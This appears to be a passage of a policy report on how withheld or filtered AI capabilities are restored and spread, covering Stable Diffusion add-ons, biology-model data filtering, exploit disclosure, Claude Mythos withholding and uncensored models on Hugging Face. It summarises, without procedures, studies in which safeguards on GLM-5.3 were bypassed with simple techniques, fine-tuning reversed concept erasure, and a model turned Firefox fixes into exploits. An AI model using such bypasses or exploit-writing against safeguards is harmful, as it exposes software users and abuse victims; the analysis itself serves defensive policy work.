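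Anthropic saw no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities. Without Anthropic's additional safeguards, though, the model refused malicious requests less often than the other models tested as AI agents. Its filters follow the same rules as those on Opus 5, but Anthropic temporarily made them more cautious, so they also block more harmless requests. Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5 six days after Opus 5.5. Constantin reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits it reserved* (2026) that it was the first Sonnet with the hacking restrictions Anthropic had previously applied only to stronger models.

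## Image and biology models trained without certain material

Anthropic's own work restored the missing ability in the Claude models, whereas the public has openly restored missing abilities to image generators on a large scale. Some biology model developers also filter their training data, but restoring what they leave out takes different skills and probably interests far fewer people.

### Stable Diffusion 2.0

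Stable Diffusion is an open-weight model that makes pictures from written descriptions. Stability AI introduced it in August 2022 and about three months later released version 2.0, for which it removed sexual images from the training data. According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, said the purpose was to protect children, not to censor nudity. An image generator can combine things that appeared only separately in its training data, so a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on legal pornography might produce images of child abuse. Mostaque argued that an open model's training data had to exclude one or the other.

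O'Brien and colleagues filtered the dangerous subject itself out of their language models' training data. Stability AI removed a mostly lawful subject because of what the model could make by combining it with another. As a result, many of the users who lost the capability had done nothing wrong.

Users also found that version 2.0 was worse at imitating certain artists and drawing celebrities. Mostaque said this was a side effect of replacing the part of the system that relates words to pictures, because the new part was trained on data with fewer artists and celebrities. In *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*, Meyer (2022) thought it reasonable to assume the company also wanted to avoid lawsuits.

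Many users were angry. Creative Bloq quotes one who wrote that the company had "nerfed" (weakened) the model, and another who said the filter reacted to "every other classical painting". The filter did remove too much, though the second user was exaggerating. Stability AI acknowledged in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that it had dramatically reduced the number of people in the training pictures. The model had become better at buildings and landscapes, but users had to work harder to get good pictures of people.

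The same announcement introduced version 2.1, about two weeks after 2.0. Stability AI had loosened the filter to keep more harmless images while still removing sexual ones, and had trained the model further on the resulting data. Users had quickly persuaded the company that its earlier filter removed too much, whereas O'Brien and colleagues worried more about filters missing harmful material.

Mostaque expected people to add back what they missed. He said critics could fine-tune the model on sexual images themselves, and compared the model to a pizza base that people cover with their own toppings. Adding content to a trained model is much easier than removing it, so it made sense to start with less. MIT had similarly told foreign buyers of Bones to add the encryption calls themselves.

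A group called Unstable Diffusion tried to use the crowdfunding site Kickstarter to raise money for an unrestricted model, which it promised would depict human anatomy better. CBR reports that the campaign raised $56,177 from 867 backers, about $65 each, before Kickstarter banned it. In the cost model, one misuser pays the whole restoration cost *R*, but here hundreds of people were willing to share it, many of them presumably to make legal pictures.

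### The old version stayed in use

People who wanted sexual images could keep using the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was free and could already generate them, so they didn't need to restore the capability to version 2.0. The filter on version 2.0 therefore made such images hardly any harder to produce.

In December 2023, a year after version 2.0 came out, researchers at Stanford University still called the older version "the most popular model for generating explicit imagery", according to Fortune (2023). Stability AI replied that it had not released that version and hosted only filtered ones. Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection said the old model could not be taken back because many people had it on their own computers.

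The Stanford team had also found more than 3,000 suspected images of child sexual abuse in the public training data. It called for models built on version 1.5 to be withdrawn if they lacked proper safeguards, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. A case study published by Partnership on AI (2024) reported that version 1.5 was still the most popular base model among people who make such images.

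People were still downloading Stable Diffusion 1.5 more than three million times a month from a single website in early 2025. Filtering a new version achieves little while the unfiltered one remains available, unless the new one is so much better that people abandon the old one. Version 2.0 was worse at drawing people, so it gave those who wanted sexual images no reason to switch.

The later filtered versions probably helped. According to Fortune, they made harmful images much harder to create. But David Thiel, who led the Stanford study, said other versions of Stable Diffusion also had some ability to produce explicit images.

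### Add-on models

Most people who customise an image generator train an add-on, usually with a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The model's original weights stay the same, and the user trains a much smaller set of extra numbers that adjust their effect.

Suppose, with invented sizes, that one part of the model is a table of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers. Changing every entry independently would mean training a million numbers. An add-on produces its changes by multiplying two narrow tables together, one of 1,000 by 10 and one of 10 by 1,000:

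new weights = original weights + *B* × *A*

Tables *B* and *A* together contain 20,000 numbers, 2% of the million in the large table. They can't produce every possible change to that table, but they are often enough to teach the model a new style, object or face.

The resulting file is small and easy to share. It generally works only with the model it was made for or a closely related one, just as McKay's changes worked only with particular versions of Netscape. Each new add-on for Stable Diffusion 1.5 therefore gave people another reason to keep using 1.5.

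### Models made to depict real people

In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute counted the publicly shared models that make realistic pictures of identifiable people. They found 34,439 models labelled "Celebrity" on Civitai, a website for sharing image models. People had downloaded these models 14.9 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 times each. Four in five of the models were LoRA add-ons.

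The label was often misleading, because some of the people were not famous. At least one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

The researchers then examined 15,349 variants of the Stable Diffusion and Flux model families on Civitai and a larger site, Hugging Face. Black Forest Labs released Flux in August 2024.

| Model family | Variants examined | Made to depict real people | Share of these depicting women |
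|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 10,991 | 810 (7%) | 95% |
| Flux | 4,358 | 1,271 (29%) | 97% |

Together, 96% of the 2,081 models of real people depicted women. None of the descriptions that the researchers read mentioned the person's consent.

Uploads to Civitai jumped in the month Flux came out. Hawkins and colleagues suggest this was because Flux made better pictures and was cheaper to customise. If so, Flux's developer made a dangerous use easier by improving the product in general, as happened with Claude Opus 5.

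These add-ons take little data or time to make. Some uploaders said they had used only 20 pictures of the person, and according to one tutorial, the process takes 15 minutes on a consumer computer. The 2,804 uploaders of "Celebrity" models earned roughly $1,500 in tips between them, although one had uploaded 975 models. Most were probably hobbyists, who did the work once and let thousands of others download the result.

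The study shows how many models were available, but not how many people used them for abuse. For ethical reasons, the researchers made no pictures with the models, so they judged their purpose from names, labels and descriptions. About one in seven of the "Celebrity" models carried the label "sexy", while far fewer than one in a hundred carried the label "nude". Uploaders had reason to be vague because Civitai's rules forbade sexual depictions of real people. The count also leaves out privately shared models, and anyone who downloads a model can make any number of pictures with it.

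There was also demand for sexual content in general, whether or not it depicted real people. Under 5% of the variants in each family advertised such content in their names, but on Hugging Face those variants accounted for 9% of the Stable Diffusion downloads and 13% of the Flux downloads, or about 700,000 a month in total.

Some of these add-ons teach the model something new instead of restoring what a developer left out. The model had probably never learned the face of a little-known Instagram user, for example, so no developer had deliberately excluded it. The add-on supplies the face, and the base model supplies the ability to draw bodies, clothes and light. A developer can weaken the base model's contribution by filtering out sexual images, but can't easily stop the model from learning a new face, because ordinary customers fine-tune image generators to add new people, objects and styles.

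### Erasing a concept from a finished model

Researchers have also tried concept erasure, which aims to remove unwanted concepts, such as nudity, from image generators that have already been trained. It is the equivalent of unlearning in language models and has similar weaknesses.

*M-ErasureBench* (2025) concludes that current erasure methods mainly disrupt the link between words and pictures and do not fully remove the concept. It also cites earlier research in which fine-tuning on a few examples brought erased concepts back.

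Ordinary customisation can have the same effect by accident. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found in *Erased but Recoverable* that fine-tuning on unrelated subjects could weaken or even reverse the erasure. Their own method lasted longer in their tests, but Qi and colleagues' results with language models are a good reason to wait for outside testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged in a November update that technical safeguards for open-weight text, image and video models were still immature.

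### The European ban on nudification systems

Stability AI chose to filter its data, but the European Union now requires some kind of safeguard. Its ban on "nudification" systems, which produce intimate pictures of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Calls for new rules grew after people used Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, to make sexualised pictures of women and girls. Seck and Maier (2026) describe an "avalanche" of such pictures, which users created and shared after Grok gained picture editing in late December 2025.

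The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds a ban to the AI Act. The ban covers child sexual abuse material, as well as realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent.

The ban applies to providers, who put AI systems on the European market or into service. They may not release a system intended to produce such material. They also may not release one in which such material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", unless the system has "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards to reliably prevent" it. Providers must be able to correct misuse they observe or others report.

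Deployers, who use AI systems in their work, break the ban only if they use a system to make such material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes purely personal use, so someone who makes these pictures privately would have to be prosecuted under other laws. According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

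The law does not strictly require providers to leave the ability out. Its introduction states that the ban should not stop them from developing the technical capability, and lists "data cleaning" as one possible safeguard, alongside refusal training, filters on requests and outputs, and restrictions on use. A provider can therefore comply by omitting, suppressing or gating the ability, as long as the measures match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely.

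Providers of open-weight models have fewer of these options, since they can't rely on gating. The law makes providers responsible for foreseeable outputs that a user can get "without requiring significant technical modification", and much will depend on that condition. Training an add-on on sexual pictures might well count as a significant modification. Downloading an add-on that somebody else has trained less clearly counts, since it takes hardly any skill. Neither the ban nor its introduction mentions add-ons, so regulators and courts will probably have to settle this.

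Before the law was adopted, AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) argued that providers who took appropriate precautions should not be liable when other people misused or broke into their systems. It raised this concern particularly for open-source developers. The final text partly addresses it. When someone gets around a safeguard, the provider has to take only the corrective measures that are reasonable for that system, given how it was released.

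A week before the ban took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it, according to the Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). The ban also can't remove copies of older models from people's computers, as Richardson pointed out about Stable Diffusion 1.5.

### Evo 2 and ESM3

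Some biology models learn from DNA or protein sequences, much as language models learn from text. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute and its partners, works with DNA, and ESM3 works with proteins. Researchers use such models to predict the effects of mutations and to design new molecules.

The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3 excluded some viral data from training for safety. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* says that the Evo 2 team left out pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms. The ESM3 team excluded viral data from the version whose weights it published.

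According to the Arc Institute, the exclusion worked as intended, and the team ensured that Evo 2 would not give productive answers about the excluded pathogens. But this weakness may not last once other people can alter the model. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) assessed data filtering on the assumption that an attacker could fine-tune the model, and concluded that current practices have limits as a safeguard. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, presents this research for a general audience. Maiwald and colleagues restored protein models for about $80 of computing, which also suggests that the protection can be short-lived.

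Developers of biology models have tried other safeguards besides filtering. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also lists unlearning, restricted access, screening of requests and generated sequences, and methods meant to stop fine-tuning from restoring a hazardous ability. Most of these have the same problem with open weights as their equivalents in language models.

The exclusions also hinder legitimate research. A team developing a treatment for a human virus may find the model weakest on the subject it studies. The team would then have good reason to restore the missing knowledge, and if it published the resulting model, other people could use it too.

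### Ordinary pictures and specialist data

A person can customise an image generator with a home computer and pictures that are easy to find, and can see at once whether it has worked. A fake intimate picture can hurt the person it depicts as soon as someone shares it.

Computing may be just as cheap in biology, but suitable data is harder to obtain and using it properly takes more knowledge. Nobody can tell just by looking at a generated sequence whether it would work, and testing it takes laboratory skill and equipment. A sequence is also harmless until someone makes something from it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that AI can now speed up laboratory work as well, so this difference between the fields may shrink.

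*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) argues for controlling data, because AI is becoming easier to obtain while biological data remains relatively expensive to produce and requires expertise. It proposes that experts agree on which types of data are most open to misuse, instead of leaving each developer to decide what to exclude. Those types would go into secure systems, while the vast majority of biological data would stay easily accessible. These controls can't recall data that is already public, so they would be most useful for data that researchers haven't published yet. Similar controls wouldn't work for image generators, because there is no practical way to restrict ordinary photographs of people.

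How useful a weak safeguard is also depends on how many people might misuse the model. Thousands of people have made or downloaded image models of real women, and each of them can harm someone on their own. A safeguard that deterred most casual users would therefore prevent a lot of abuse, even if experts could easily remove it. In biology, the worry is that a few skilled people could cause a disaster, and a weak safeguard is least likely to stop skilled people.

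## Exploits and AI models kept from release

If a maker keeps the whole product to itself, outsiders have nothing to retrain or modify, but somebody else usually publishes something as good sooner or later. What the maker gains is therefore mostly time:

time bought = date of the first public equivalent − date the maker withheld the product

The date of the first equivalent is often debatable, because a rival product may match the withheld one at only some tasks, or may be available to the public only with a company's filters in place. The delay gained by withholding a product also does little good unless defenders use it.

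### Attack code that researchers hold back

For decades, security researchers have had to decide how much to disclose about the vulnerabilities they find. They can tell the software's maker in private, announce that the flaw exists, explain how it works, or publish an exploit. Many hold back the explanation and the exploit until users have had time to install a fix. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to release one. Since 2021, if the maker meets that deadline, the team has waited until 30 days after the fix to publish the technical details.

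In 2008 Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. An attacker could have used it to send a bank's customers to a fake site. Kaminsky kept it secret for months while software makers prepared a joint fix. On 8 July he announced that the flaw existed, but he planned to withhold the details for 29 days, until a conference talk on 6 August, and asked other researchers not to speculate in public before then. On 21 July, 13 days after the announcement, one of them guessed the method, and a security company that already knew the details published them by mistake. Metasploit had working attack code two days later.

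Even if nobody discloses the details of a vulnerability, a skilled reader can find it from the fix, which changes the faulty part of the program. Writing the exploit then used to take an expert some time. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 exploits and found that developers needed a median of 22 days to turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit.

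Defenders now have less time to respond to published vulnerabilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* gives Rapid7's figures for the delay between a vulnerability's publication and its appearance on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The median fell from 8.5 days to 5 in 2025, and the mean from 61 days to 28.5. Rapid7 attributes part of the change to AI and automation. However, the delay depends on when an agency updates the list, so faster updates would also shorten it. The list also leaves out flaws that nobody attacks.

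The security company VulnCheck found that attackers had used about 29% of known exploited vulnerabilities on or before the day of disclosure, according to DefenderMate's *Your Exploitation Window Just Collapsed*. A researcher who withholds the exploit when announcing such a flaw is too late to keep it from the first attackers but can still keep it from others.

The most direct evidence about AI comes from a test on Firefox. The browser is open source, so outsiders can read a security fix before the finished update reaches users. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) gave such fixes to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each, that required only one click from the victim. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the model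 did this without human help and that Firefox has over 200 million users.

In the cost model, replacing an exploit that a researcher is withholding costs $1,000. The test was controlled and covered only one browser, and other programs may be harder to exploit. But for open-source software, withholding attack code now seems to delay attacks only briefly once the fix is public, and the maker gains more by getting the update to users quickly.

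### The debate over publishing attack tools

People who publish exploits argue that criminals will write their own anyway, while a hospital's security staff don't have time to write them. With a published exploit, the staff can check whether their machines are vulnerable and whether the fix works. Publication also puts pressure on software makers, who might otherwise ignore a flaw that few people know about. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* that disclosure made a maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. But they studied the disclosure of vulnerabilities, which doesn't require publishing code that exploits them.

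Opponents reply that a working exploit gives an expert's ability to thousands of people who could never have written it. The harm then falls on users who had no say in the decision to publish. In 2002 the researcher David Litchfield demonstrated attack code for a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed in its database software. Six months after the fix, somebody used that code as a model for Slammer, a worm that infected about 75,000 computers, most of them within ten minutes. Litchfield later questioned whether publishing such code did more good than harm.

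Slammer supports both sides to some extent. Its author borrowed code that Litchfield had published, but a capable programmer could have written the worm without it, and the victims had gone half a year without installing the available fix.

Whether to publish an exploit depends largely on how skilled the attackers are. If most of them can write exploits themselves, publication gives them little and helps defenders a good deal, but if most can only run other people's code, withholding the exploit protects many victims. With a model that can write exploits, unskilled attackers no longer need a published one and unskilled defenders can make their own tests, so whether to release the model matters more than whether to publish an exploit.

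### GPT-2

OpenAI was the first well-known developer to withhold a language model because it might be misused. GPT-2, which it announced on 14 February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and could continue a text convincingly for several paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce false news and spam in bulk. At first it released only a version less than a tenth of the size, then larger versions in May and August while it and outside researchers studied the risks.

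On 22 August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, released their own full-size model. They had followed OpenAI's published description and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, and said they had no previous experience with language models. They argued that since others could do the same, releasing the model would help people working on ways to detect machine-written text.

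OpenAI had therefore gained just over six months. It published the full GPT-2 in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay probably prevented little harm, because GPT-2 was not very dangerous. But OpenAI had also wanted AI developers to get used to thinking about release before their models became dangerous, and GPT-2's harmlessness matters less for that purpose.

### Claude Mythos Preview

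Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release on 7 April 2026. It warned that the model might be used in cyberattacks unless software makers could first test it against their own defences, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and others got access through a programme called Project Glasswing.

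A company that calls its own product too dangerous to sell also gets a lot of publicity, so outside evidence matters. Mythos Preview ran code of its choosing through 21 of the 41 browser vulnerabilities in ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed. Anthropic reports that no other model succeeded with any of them under the same conditions, though one succeeded with two with the help of proprietary software.

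Mythos Preview completed the attack on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, according to AppSec Adventures' summary, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps. A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

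Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, accepted the reasoning. He noted that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). He expected similar abilities to spread soon, so he thought it was urgent to give the software industry some time.

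On 22 May, Anthropic researchers Cheng and Lucas (2026) predicted in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that models as capable as Mythos would be widely available within 6 to 12 months, or between late November 2026 and May 2027.

### Fable 5 and the export controls

Anthropic itself made a model of this kind public less than three weeks after that forecast. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model, to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Mythos 5 runs with the safeguards lifted in selected areas, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

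Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) has a misleading headline, because the model it describes, Fable 5, has those capabilities. Anthropic gated them rather than leaving them out. When a user asks about certain subjects, including cybersecurity and biology, Anthropic's filters send the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. Vetted customers who get Mythos 5 can use the capabilities without training the model further. Anyone who got past Fable 5's filters could also use them immediately, while getting past Opus 4.8's filters would only give access to a model much worse at writing exploits.

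The filters affect only a small part of ordinary use. According to ChatAI's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Restricted Mythos 5 Model*, Anthropic deliberately made the filters cautious so that it could release the model sooner, but said that fewer than 5% of sessions on average fell back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares a later pair of models on a test of scientific research. The filtered model scored 74.6% and the other 75.3%, a difference Anthropic attributes to tasks where the filters were triggered.

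Gating also lets a developer withdraw the product. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw both models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had written a report about finding vulnerabilities with the model. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read the report, thought the government's response was disproportionate because the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask.

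Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, but it restored Mythos 5 only for a set of US organisations that the government had approved. For nearly three weeks, even vetted defenders had no access to a tool they had just received.

### How far open-weight models are behind

Gating a model achieves much less once an open-weight model can do the same things. AISI measures how far open-weight models lag by finding the closed model that performed similarly and counting the months between the two releases:

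lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the closed model it matches

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched the best closed models of February on 70 short tasks, which tested skills such as finding flaws in websites. In long attacks on simulated networks, it did only as well as Opus 4.5, from the previous November. AISI considered the network result weaker evidence because it tested the models on fewer networks than short tasks.

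The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. One long attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. It cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, but that model did much worse.

AISI warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview. As of July, they had not done so. When AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, it failed to gain full control through any of the 41 vulnerabilities, while the most capable models did so through an average of 20.

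Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 three weeks after those results, on 14 August. Anthropic had avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks, but Z.ai had specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, apparently on ExploitBench. A difference of six could easily be luck, so by this measure an open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview.

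Z.ai also withheld its model's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, then published them under a licence that lets anyone use and change them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary limits with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable hacking models. Two weeks is long enough to find some problems with the safeguards, but it leaves very little time to fix the world's software.

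| Withheld | First public equivalent | Time bought |
|---|---|---|
| Details of Kaminsky's flaw, 8 July 2008 | accidental publication, 21 July 2008 | 13 days |
| GPT-2, 14 February 2019 | Gokaslan and Cohen's model, 22 August 2019 | just over 6 months |
| Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | Fable 5, with filters, 9 June 2026 | 9 weeks |
| Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | GLM-5.3's weights, late August 2026 | under 5 months |
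| Mythos 5, 9 June 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, November 2026 | about 5 months |

The last row depends on Kimi K3.1 Pro's result on AISI's simulated networks and may not apply to writing exploits. AISI took the result as a sign that the lag had stayed roughly the same since July and that the ability available to everyone had risen.

Epoch AI's estimate is a little longer. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, combined results from several tests and found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. Part of the difference may come from the date each estimate counts back from. AISI uses the day the open-weight model came out, while Mantell and Stewart (2026), writing in *The Epoch Brief* in October, described Barry's result as a comparison between "today's" best open-weight model and closed models of 6 to 7 months before.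 Mythos Preview was announced roughly that long before October.

Whichever figure is better, Cheng and Lucas were too optimistic. Their earliest date for wide availability was late November, and GLM-5.3's weights were public about three months earlier. If Anthropic's own researchers could be off by this much, defenders should probably not count on getting the full length of any predicted delay.

Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 safeguards, which Baptista and Chen list as screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work and training to reject malicious tasks. But in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past these safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor with its own policy to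 defend. Still, the exact percentage matters less for a model that people can download.

### What defenders did with the time

Glasswing began with about 50 organisations and later added about 150 more, in over fifteen countries. Its members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Without the programme, attackers with a similar model might have found many of the same flaws first.

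But finding a flaw does not fix it, and a fix protects only the users who install it. Lee's Firefox test suggests that a capable model can use any published fix to work out where to attack, so a programme that produces thousands of fixes also gives attackers thousands of starting points against people who update late. Leaving the flaws alone would still be worse, but the benefit of fixing them depends on how fast ordinary users update, and access to Mythos Preview did nothing to speed that up.

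It is hard to tell from actual attacks whether the time was enough. By 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. According to Blanco, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open-weight models. But the lack of attributed attacks is weaker evidence than it seems, because an attacker who runs a model on private computers leaves no record with any AI company, and investigators may never learn which model wrote an exploit.

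Later that month, so many critical vulnerabilities became public that people began to speak of "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, saw this as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. The teams that respond to such emergencies were under strain, which Lambert thought looked like the system working. We would expect a wave of disclosures if defenders were searching hard, but disclosures also give attackers more to use, and we can't tell from their number alone which effect is larger.

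Z.ai objected to how Anthropic had distributed this head start, arguing that open-source developers and smaller security teams should also have advanced defensive tools, instead of a few companies controlling them. The objection has some merit. A large company in Glasswing could spend the summer searching its own products for vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview, while a volunteer who maintains a program used by thousands of businesses might have had no access. Once GLM-5.3 was public, attackers could search that program with a comparable model when the volunteer was only starting to.

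People outside Glasswing didn't have Mythos Preview, but while it was the only model of its kind, most attackers had no such model either. Outsiders also benefited whenever a Glasswing member fixed software they used. They were worse off than the members, but not obviously worse off than if Anthropic had released the model to everyone, including attackers, in April.

Anthropic has since widened access by letting security teams apply for advanced cyber abilities on several models, including Mythos 5.2. But by default, it keeps customers' data from Mythos models for 30 days to monitor safety. GLM-5.3 requires no application, and Fasano and colleagues accept that it can help defenders as well as attackers. However, it has 320 billion parameters, so a small team would need expensive hardware or a company to host it.

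## How restored versions spread, and who uses them

Few people could retrain a language model or write their own attack software, so a restored capability adds most to misuse when someone skilled publishes it and less skilled people use it. That person usually uploads the modified version to a public host, such as GitHub for code or Hugging Face for AI models. Others download it or use a service built on it. Researchers have measured parts of this process for attack tools and for language models.

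### Public attack tools in malware

In *Advanced Pasta Threat* (2020), Paul Litvak of the Israeli security company Intezer looked for traces of public attack tools in real malware, to bring some data to the debate over publishing such tools. Developers had released these tools complete, so nobody had to restore anything, but the study shows what attackers do with an ability once it is free to download.

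The same source code can produce different machine code depending on the settings used to turn it into a program. *The OST map* describes how Litvak built the tools with many different settings, collected the resulting patterns of machine code and searched for them in a database of millions of malware samples. For tools written as scripts, Litvak relied on security companies' reports of attacks.

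ZDNet's *Malware gangs love open source offensive hacking tools* (2020) counts 129 tools. The Daily Swig (2020), which interviewed Litvak, reports a total of 109, made up of 80 tools that Intezer checked by their code, plus 29 scripts.

Both criminal gangs and government hackers adopted public tools. They most often used code that runs a program inside another program's memory, and remote access tools, which let an attacker control someone else's computer.

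They mostly left alone the tools for stealing login details. Litvak thought this was because criminals could get better ones on underground forums, which in the cost model means that they had a superior substitute. (The category must be narrower than it sounds, because Mimikatz, which extracts passwords from a Windows computer's memory, was very popular. ZDNet counts it among tools for moving from one computer to the next.)

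Attackers also rarely used tools that took a deeper understanding to operate, even obviously powerful ones. Litvak therefore advised authors to make their attack tools more complicated, or at least to include odd details that security software can recognise. Mimikatz already had such a detail, because the tickets it forges to prove identity on a Windows network last ten years by default, which is highly unusual.

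The advice about complexity is plausible, but it rests on a correlation. Complicated tools may also be less useful to criminals, and the groups skilled enough to use them may be better at disguising borrowed code. Complexity protects a tool only until somebody writes an easier version. In the BlueKeep attacks, the criminals put up with configuring the module themselves rather than wait for an easier version.

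Attackers can also use a tool widely without needing it much. Litvak told The Daily Swig that the least skilled groups copied and pasted code they hardly understood, and often forgot to remove text that gave them away. These groups probably gained an ability they would otherwise have lacked. But Turla, a state-backed espionage group, had started its attacks with Metasploit for two years so that if an attack failed, investigators would find only traces of a tool anybody could have used.

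Attackers who share tools are in one way easier to catch, because a single pattern can expose many of them. Intezer searched for a public library that the Lazarus group had borrowed, and found malware from the group that almost no security product had detected. Litvak remained unsure whether publishing such tools does more good than harm, and was most doubtful about those that contain everything an intruder needs.

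### AdaptixC2

AdaptixC2 is a free tool of this kind, and its code is on GitHub. It lets security testers control computers they have already broken into. An early version came out in August 2024, according to Briefly's *Russian Ransomware Gangs Weaponize Open-Source AdaptixC2 for Advanced Attacks*. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, saw attackers using it in May 2025.

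Security Boulevard's *Threat Actors Weaponizing Open Source AdaptixC2 Tied to Russian Underworld* summarises further reports from that year. Investigators found a partner of the Akira ransomware group using AdaptixC2 in August. In October the security company Silent Push linked it to criminals with ties to several other ransomware groups, and Kaspersky found that attackers were spreading it through a public library of software packages.

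*AdaptixC2 Uncovered* counts 102 active servers. A server count alone doesn't reveal how many belong to criminals, since legitimate testers run the same software.

Silent Push traced much of the tool's development to a person who advertised themselves as both a security tester and a malware developer. It found too little evidence to determine how far this person was involved in any crime, but criminals could get the tool whatever its author intended.

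Unit 42 examined two infections and was highly confident that the attackers in one of them had used AI to generate code. If AI can do the difficult parts of setting up an attack, the complexity that Litvak recommended will deter fewer people than it did in 2020.

### Language models without refusals

Three studies have counted modified language models on Hugging Face. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) started from known examples and traced how other models and datasets descended from them. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) searched for words such as "uncensored" in names, labels and descriptions. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) also used a search, then GPT-5 to sort the results. All three count repositories, the pages from which people download models, so several entries may be copies of the same model.

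| | Lin and colleagues | Sokhansanj | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest data | March 2025 | September 2025 | March 2026 |
| Total counted | 11,598 | 8,608 | 12,360 |
| What the total includes | modified models, and base models that never had refusals | models with telling labels, including "roleplay" | 3,471 originals, 8,164 repackaged copies, 547 blends of models and 178 datasets |

The studies counted different things, so their totals are not evidence of a fall and then a rise. All the totals are small compared with the more than 2 million public models that Hugging Face (2026) reports for 2025.

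10a Labs found that at least 1,055 accounts had published original models without refusals, and three in five of these accounts had published only one. Only 24% of them also compressed models to run on ordinary computers. Compression was much more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of the 8,164 compressed copies. One of the three took public requests and had about 3,000 discussions with users.

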